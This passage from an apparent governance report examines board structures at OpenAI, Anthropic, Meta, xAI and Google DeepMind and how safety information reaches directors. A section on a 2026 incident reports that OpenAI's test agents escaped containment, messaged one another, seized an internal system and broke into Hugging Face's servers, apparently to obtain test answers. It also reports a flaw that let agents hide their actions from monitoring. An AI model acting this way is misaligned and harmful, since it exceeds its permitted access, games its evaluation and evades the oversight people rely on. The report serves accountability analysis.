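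OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also vague. Fortune (2026) traced the wording through the nonprofit's past filings and quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who said that since neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." The rule forbids a director from arguing that investors need the revenue, but it would allow a good-faith argument that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner.

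The rule also binds directors, but employees make most safety decisions. Not For Private Gain recounted that on 27 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC at the time. If nobody did, a rule about what directors may consider could not have made a difference.

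#### The Foundation is also an investor

The Foundation is one of the PBC's largest investors, so it is not independent of investors' financial interests. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

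Under the 2025 conditions, OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions, and the Foundation is a stockholder. For most other business decisions, OpenAI's defenders can fairly argue that a rising share price also serves the mission, because the Foundation spends its money on good causes. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, so it takes unusual discipline to ignore that wealth in safety decisions.

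#### Directors whose firms are customers

Most of the PBC's directors must be independent. OpenAI easily meets this requirement as far as employment is concerned, because Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company. Whether a director has some other tie that could compromise their judgement is a matter of opinion, and the agreement leaves that decision to the PBC's own board.

Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's website profiles Vélez's and Vince's companies as customers. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, Vince was to chair the audit committee. The California agreement allows only independent directors on that committee, so OpenAI's board must regard him as independent despite the business relationship.

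A bank's chief executive who sits on OpenAI's board gains little personally if the company releases a model in March rather than June, and a bank has more to lose than most customers from a model that leaks data or produces false information. But a chief executive who has built products on OpenAI's models needs the company to stay in business and needs to stay on good terms with it. Such a director might vote for a delay without much difficulty and still hesitate to vote against Altman. Being a customer is therefore a greater problem for a director's independence from management than for their vote on any single safety decision.

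Listing OpenAI's shares would do little to settle whether its directors are independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, for instance, a director who runs one of a listed company's customers automatically fails the independence test only if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the listed company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. If the listed company had revenue of $30 billion, the director's company could pay it $1.4 billion a year without triggering an automatic failure. The board must still decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement, so independence depends partly on the directors' opinions of each other.

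Some other directors' ties look more serious. The *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that Adam D'Angelo, like Altman, owns part of Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. OpenAI has listed both men as independent. D'Angelo's alleged stake is more troubling because he would profit personally if OpenAI bought more chips, which it does when it trains larger models. The *Report Card* also puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These ties don't prove that any director has voted for private gain, but they show that a board can consist almost entirely of formally independent directors while several of them have something to gain from the company's growth.

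#### The company supplies the Foundation's staff

The Foundation depends heavily on the PBC, the company it controls. The PBC must lend it employees and give it access to research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. But the people who help the Foundation examine the PBC may be PBC employees who will return to their usual managers afterwards.

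The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own experts. By September 2026 it had hired staff to make grants, but it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was working full-time on overseeing the PBC. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on how their two sets of duties differ, and even this course comes from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

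#### Whether OpenAI has kept its promises

The PBC must publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found no published report when it checked in September 2026. The coalition expected the first one soon, since the anniversary fell in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. A detailed report would be the easiest way for the public to find out which directors the board considers independent, what staff the SSC has and how often it has used its power to halt a release.

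The attorneys general do not have to wait for the report. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet the California attorney general every quarter. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI can contest these allegations, but Bonta, who had accepted its new structure a year earlier, evidently did not think its boards had done enough to protect the public.

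### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company's investors normally choose its directors. Anthropic's founders wanted to raise money without giving investors that much control, so in 2023 they created Class T stock and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove directors but brings it no profit. According to Anthropic, the trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

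Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power to elect directors in stages. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust has the right to elect four. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote in choosing them.

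The trustees cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust acts only through the board. If the trustees lost confidence in him and the directors they had appointed disagreed, they would have to remove those directors, appoint others and wait for the new majority to act. They would need good candidates ready and enough information to be confident in such a drastic step.

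For part of 2026, the Trust did not have a working majority on the board. According to loops, one of the four board seats it fills was empty in early October. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Razavi. In a three-to-three tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote. No such tie is publicly known, and the Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. But an oversight body that leaves a seat empty gives up some authority in practice, even though its formal powers are unchanged.

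#### Who can change the Trust

In 2024 the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic's shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent and the company had not published the details. Anthropic had disclosed this override in 2023. It described the Trust as an experiment and the override as a "failsafe" that would let a large supermajority of shareholders correct the Trust's design if it turned out badly. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.

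Before November 2025, one route to overriding the Trust required 75% of a subset of the voting power, and another depended on majorities among the founders and preferred shareholders, according to a partly automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In October 2026 loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for an override and found only a procedure for converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one, which needs the Trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

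Anthropic's explanation for the override was reasonable for a young company. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or fall under somebody's influence, and without an override nobody could replace them. The explanation is less persuasive as a reason for secrecy, because outsiders cannot tell how strong the Trust is without knowing how many votes it takes to overrule it and who holds them.

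According to the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, the seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, Financial Express reported. The share also helps elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so in practice the founders choose those directors.

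Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have a separate Class E stock that votes on limited matters. If this reading is right, the people best placed to overrule the Trust are now the company's own leaders and staff, whereas critics in 2024 worried mainly about investors such as large technology companies. Technical staff would also have unusual influence, because founders who wanted to override the Trust to release a risky model would have to persuade employees to vote with them, including some who had worked on the model's safety tests.

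#### How independent the Trust's directors are

Anthropic's structure does well at maintaining independence from investors' financial interests. The trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, gain nothing from a higher share price, and public shareholders cannot remove the directors the trustees elect.

Anthropic's structure does less well on independence from management, because the company's founders also manage it. Since the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. This exemption was intended for companies with one dominant shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used it to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on its nominating committee. This gives an executive a formal role in choosing directors, although the trustees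 still make the final decision on the four seats they fill. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus also warned investors that the interests of the Trust and of the founders may differ from theirs.

Mowshowitz also complained that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its choice of directors supports this. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. When the Trust appointed Narasimhan, Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is relevant because a drug company's chief executive often has to judge whether a product is safe from trials that other people ran. But a drug company also has to convince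 an outside regulator before it sells anything, and its trials follow methods that have been standard for decades. AI companies have no such regulator and no such established methods for testing their models, so the committee needs somebody who can tell when a test is badly designed.

Once most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will be able to replace only about a third of the directors in a year. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. Until then, the Trust is more like a partner of the founders. It can outvote them on the board as long as it keeps its seats filled and does not provoke them into using the override.

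### Companies where a founder or parent decides

These structures may make little practical difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interests. All three need to raise huge sums for computing power, regardless of their charters. "Ultimately" is too strong, though. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and the chair of an ordinary board committee would have had no comparable right to insist on a delay.

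At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board. He owns roughly 13% of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes. Shareholders elect the directors every year, so Zuckerberg can in effect choose all of them. Most of the directors are independent in the usual sense of not being employed by Meta. They can question Zuckerberg, and the board can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote the directors out and have their successors reinstate him. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but these proposals cannot pass while Zuckerberg votes against them.

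Founder control makes a company's caution depend on one person's judgement. At Meta, a safety researcher who cannot persuade Zuckerberg has little to gain from persuading the board. But Zuckerberg also does not need to please investors, and nobody could stop him if he decided to delay a model for safety reasons.

Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which makes the Grok models. He founded xAI in 2023 as a PBC in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and holds a majority of its votes, so the directors who now oversee xAI, along with rockets and satellites, owe their seats to him. The loss of PBC status shows that a stated public purpose can be weak when changing it doesn't require the approval of anyone independent of the founder. At OpenAI, the Foundation would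 have to approve such a change and notify the California attorney general in advance.

#### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google DeepMind's leaders once tried to get this kind of protection. Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board for its technology, but never announced who the members were. Over the following years, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused and that DeepMind had told its staff in April that the talks were over. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

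Google had strong reasons to refuse. It had paid for years of losses at DeepMind and written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. Companies rarely give up control of a laboratory after spending that much on it. Google's shareholders might also have asked what they were getting in return.

DeepMind's founders had bargaining power because Google needed them and they could have left. This kept the negotiations going for years, but it was not enough to change who owned the company, because they had already sold it to Google and needed Google's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic created their structures in more favourable circumstances. OpenAI was a nonprofit before it had any investors, and Anthropic's founders still controlled the company when they set up the Trust, so they could make accepting it a condition of investing.

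In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google DeepMind has no separate board of outside directors, so Alphabet's board oversees it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, and neither is the chief executive, so Alphabet's directors could dismiss Pichai with the founders' support. Meta's directors have no similar support against Zuckerberg, because he is both chief executive and controlling shareholder.

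### Who can appoint, remove and overrule directors

Shareholders generally cannot reverse a board's decision directly. They overrule directors by replacing them, which is why the last two columns are often similar.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who can remove them | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The existing directors | The existing directors | A court, if an attorney general sues and wins |
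| OpenAI PBC | The Foundation | The Foundation; other shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board a year | The Foundation, on safety and on changes to the mission or to control |
| Anthropic | The Trust for a majority; in practice the founders for the rest | The Trust for its own directors; in practice the founders for the rest | The Trust, by replacing its directors; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz |
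| Meta | In practice, Mark Zuckerberg | In practice, Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg, by replacing them |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | In practice, Elon Musk, for SpaceX's board | In practice, Elon Musk | Elon Musk, by replacing them |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The same shareholders | Page and Brin, if they agree, by replacing them |

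## How safety information reaches the board

Directors can question a chief executive, stop a model or vote to dismiss someone only if they know something is wrong, and most of what they know comes from the chief executive. The chief executive usually helps set the agenda for board meetings, approves the papers directors read beforehand and decides which employees present to them.

It is mostly sensible for the chief executive to choose what safety information the board sees. A company with thousands of employees produces far more test results, bug reports and worries than a part-time director could read, and the chief executive has the widest view. But directors cannot judge the selection from the board papers alone, which can look the same whether nothing went wrong that quarter or managers kept the bad news to themselves. Blue Bell's directors, for example, heard about a good sanitation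 audit but could not have learned from it that other tests were finding listeria.

Safety information can fail to reach the board without anyone lying. A researcher may not report an odd result because they aren't sure it means anything. A manager may not pass it on because they think the team has already fixed the problem, and an executive may leave it out because the board has only two hours.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

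Helen Toner, an independent director of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*. She must have meant the outside directors, since Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever both sat on the board and worked at the company. Toner also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

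Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of the podcast, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed out that an independent review found the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or security. But a board can dismiss an executive for other reasons and still have known too little about safety.

The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence of concealment than it sounds, because OpenAI presented it as a research preview and its model was closely related to ones the company already offered to developers. An executive could honestly have thought it too minor to mention. But if the chief executive alone decides which releases are important, directors will miss any that the chief executive wrongly considers minor or would rather not discuss. A rule that directors receive a list of every planned release would deal with both problems.

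OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The dispute over the model concerns the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. In a memo to the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, then the technology chief, about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about review by the Deployment Safety Board. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer to assume more broadly that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

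These allegations are separate. Altman could have misreported Kwon's opinion about a model that the Deployment Safety Board later reviewed, or the model could have gone unreviewed because of an honest misunderstanding.

Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of either. In a deposition in October 2025, he said his information came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but later realised he did not. He did not withdraw the accusation, but he said second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He did not recall any discussion with the other directors about interviewing the people named in his memo.

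Murati could say what Altman had told her, and Kwon could say what advice he had given. The Deployment Safety Board's records should show whether it reviewed the model, and a director could have asked for them in a single email. Sutskever gave the independent directors information they would probably not have received from Altman. But that information had also passed through other people, and a director may be less inclined to check what a trusted senior scientist says than what a chief executive already under suspicion says.

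### What a second channel adds

Most safety concerns can fail to reach the board even if every manager means well and forwards most of the concerns they receive. Suppose a researcher's concern has to pass through four layers of management, and each manager forwards it with probability 0.7. If the managers decide independently, the probability that the board hears of the concern is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

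Now suppose the company adds an independent channel, perhaps an auditor who talks to researchers and reports to directors, and that this channel works half the time. The board misses the concern only if both channels fail, which happens with probability 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, so it hears of the concern 62% of the time. Without the auditor, each of the four managers would have to forward about 89% of concerns to reach the same rate.

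The 62% figure is correct only if the two channels fail independently. If the same things block both, the auditor often misses the same concerns the managers drop. In the extreme case, the managers' report gets through only when the auditor's does too, so the board hears about a concern 50% of the time, the same as with the auditor alone.

Where the second channel starts also matters. If the auditor learns only of concerns that the first two managers have already forwarded, and reports half of those, the board hears of a concern 37% of the time. If the auditor sees only what the fourth manager has decided to send to the board, the figure falls back to 24%. Real managers are more likely to forward an alarming concern than a dull one, so these percentages are not realistic estimates. They do suggest asking how many of the people who might drop a concern any new channel bypasses.

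### Committee briefings and board observers

A board committee can hear from technical staff directly and ask follow-up questions. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays. He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before a final review, and that some of these requests had delayed a model too. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the company had not pushed back.

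The findings of such a committee belong to directors from the start, and management cannot redact them. But management prepares the briefings and can leave something out or raise it late. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff, which judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the group makes its recommendations to the company's leadership. The SSC could ask to see these recommendations as the group wrote them, including any that the leadership rejected. Otherwise, its members may hear only the leadership's conclusion.

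Kolter and Paul Christiano are non-voting observers on the company's board and also sit on the SSC, so whatever they learn at board meetings reaches the committee immediately. But observers receive roughly what the directors receive, after every manager has filtered it. An expert observer is useful mainly for noticing what is missing from the board papers, such as a test that somebody should have run. Companies often reserve the right to exclude observers from legally privileged discussions, and whoever granted the seat can usually take it away. Kolter's seat is safer than most because it is among the conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general in 2025.

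### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should have them too. He built on the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, which divides responsibility for risk as follows:

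- The first line consists of the people who do the risky work. In an AI company, these are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release models.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk, security and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge it, but still answer to management.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and tells the board what it finds.

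Most AI companies' safety teams belong to the first or second line, and even an excellent team's reports reach the board through the chief executive. Schuett argued that an auditor would give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and how well it manages them, and could also receive concerns from whistleblowers.

If the reporting line works, managers can reply to an audit but cannot edit it, though they can still delay it by handing over documents slowly. The board or its audit committee should control the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, because an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss is little more independent than a manager.

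Schuett acknowledged that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's quality depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest to fix in AI. Most internal auditors trained on financial controls, and a company that wanted auditors who could tell good safety tests from bad ones would have to recruit from the same small pool as its research teams. Stock exchange rules don't help much either. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, whose rules apply to Anthropic, does not.

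Auditing how safety information travels through a company is much easier than auditing a model, and it does not require the auditor to understand everything. For example, an auditor could take twenty unusual results that researchers recorded last quarter and count how many reached the head of safety and how many reached a director.

### Evaluators working inside the company

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, usually with whatever access the developer chose to give them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

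Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may redact only narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

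Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its independent evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR has more access than the other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

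- Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of a kind called reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish.

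OpenAI's terms give evaluators less freedom than Anthropic gives METR. Apollo's six researchers have four months and will publish two reports. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also request delays to publication, according to its announcement of the programme.

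The restrictions on talking to employees may matter more. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

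In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. For directors, Von Arx's argument is stronger, because a document the company hands over has usually passed through several managers, while a worried engineer can describe the problem firsthand.

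A pilot review at OpenAI that summer had placed more restrictions on publication. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

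Both companies set up their programmes voluntarily under political pressure, and presumably either could end them or let them lapse. Apollo's access will run out after four months unless OpenAI renews it. The reported terms at both companies give evaluators no right to brief the board. Directors can read what the evaluators publish, but a redacted report gives a member of the SSC no more information than it gives a journalist.

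This would be easy to fix. Trade secrets and customer data are good reasons to keep part of a report from the public, but not from directors, who have a duty to keep the company's secrets. OpenAI could agree that the SSC gets every report in full on the day management gets it. The same rule might help even more at Anthropic, because neither member of the board's safety and risk committee comes from AI research, and METR's team could explain to them what a test had failed to measure.

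### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment, reaching the internet on 8 July and breaking into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report and its blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates for what people at the company noticed:

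- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and sees agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Responders connect it to the hacking test but advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal system. They take it offline and rebuild it.
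- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacts it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start shutting down the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI works out that its own agents were probably behind the break-in. It says so publicly a day later.

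One team saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about them. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI has admitted that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident.

Much less is public about the SSC. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review, so the SSC must have known by about then. OpenAI did not say when it first told the committee, and in September Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier containment failures.

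The information seems to have got stuck between teams long before it could reach the board, so even if the SSC heard nothing before 20 July, this would not prove that anybody hid the problem from it. Responders who thought in June that the test could safely continue had little reason to alert a director. Any channel that relied on senior managers would have failed as the ordinary one did, because the managers didn't know about the problem either.

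Committee briefings would probably not have helped much. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a committee that focuses on releases might not have discussed it. Observers would have heard no more than the board did.

Internal auditors would have had a better chance of finding the problem, because they do not have to wait for an alarm. OpenAI already had systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who asked in June for a list of tests running without this monitoring could have found the gap without knowing about the agents' messages.

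Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have heard about the May sighting from the people who made it, depending on the evaluators' terms. With the freedom METR now has at Anthropic, a conversation over lunch could have been enough. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer outside the approved list could not properly have discussed the sighting until Apollo had involved OpenAI. That might not have stopped a determined engineer, but the May team apparently did not realize how serious its discovery was, and people rarely go through a formal procedure to mention something that merely looks odd.

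OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Representative Greg Casar's letter to Altman (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Under either set of dates, the investigators could not examine what happened in late May, when staff first noticed the problem, or OpenAI's response after 19 July. Their 91-page report could explain much about the agents' behaviour but very little about why people at OpenAI did not pass on the warnings, which matters at least as much to a board.

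Besides pausing some training, OpenAI has rewritten its incident-response rules. The new rules are supposed to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when responders let the test continue because nobody saw a reason to stop it. But the incident-response changes listed in OpenAI's technical report do not include a rule on when to tell the SSC. If staff had been required to report every escape from a test environment to the committee within, say, two days, directors might have been asking questions in May.

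### Official inquiries

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Altman about the incident. Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote on 31 July and showed an interest in how companies secure the places where they develop and test models. Casar wrote on 10 August, found OpenAI's reply insufficient and wrote again on 2 September. He still wanted to know how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as reported.

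On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the SSC had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation. He also requested a list of any SSC recommendations that the company had rejected or not carried out, and set a deadline of 24 September. He quoted an OpenAI employee, who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If the remark is accurate, the July break-in was part of a pattern that staff had known about for some time, and the SSC needed to hear about the pattern as well as the break-in.

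Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through a Senate subcommittee on the same day. He called OpenAI's decision to keep testing "reckless", complained that the company had redacted important details from its account, and asked for internal records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, CNA reported. Records would be more useful than answers, because an email from May or SSC minutes would show who knew what without relying on anyone's memory.

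California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger means of getting them. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and the lawsuit he filed in November names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, so the nonprofit will have to respond too. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

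According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found and that OpenAI has investigated openly. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the case reaches an exchange of documents, Bonta's lawyers could compare the list of more than 80 incidents with the SSC's minutes to see how many the committee had heard about and how soon.

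## How staff raise concerns, and what protects them

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

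An employee who gets that answer can drop the matter or take it to somebody else. If they take it further, they could lose their job, and the risk depends largely on whom they tell.

### Five ways to raise a concern

Most concerns go to a manager, who knows the project and can often fix the problem the same day. But the manager also knows who complained, and usually influences that person's assignments and pay. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises whistleblowers in AI companies, takes this as a sign that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. This is weak evidence, because if most employees report internally first, they will make up most of the cases even if the risk is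 small.

An anonymous channel hides the employee's name, but the details in a report can still reveal who wrote it. If only four people ran a test, a detailed report about it narrows the possible sources to those four. The company also usually runs the channel and chooses who investigates the report.

Staff can bypass their managers by writing to a board member, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023. The board member may then ask the chief executive to respond, and the chief executive may work out who complained. Managers may also see the message as disloyal, even when it is accurate.

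Reporting to a government agency usually gives staff the strongest legal protection, and companies generally cannot forbid it by contract. Some US laws protect only people who report to an agency. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside their company. The risks are mostly practical. The agency may take months to act or may not understand the problem, and colleagues may guess who contacted it in the meantime.

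Employees who go to the press or publish a document themselves take the greatest risk. The company can fire them and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they cannot take back a secret that turns out to help a competitor or a hostile government. But going public can work when a company denies the facts. *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* recounts that Microsoft at first denied testing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from OpenAI's safety board, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

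Some researchers also talk to outside safety organisations such as METR, often as part of their job. Whistleblower laws mostly don't cover these conversations, because the organisations are neither the employer nor the government. This gap became important in October 2026.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) includes whistleblower protections written for companies that train the largest AI models. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

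The protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents are:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
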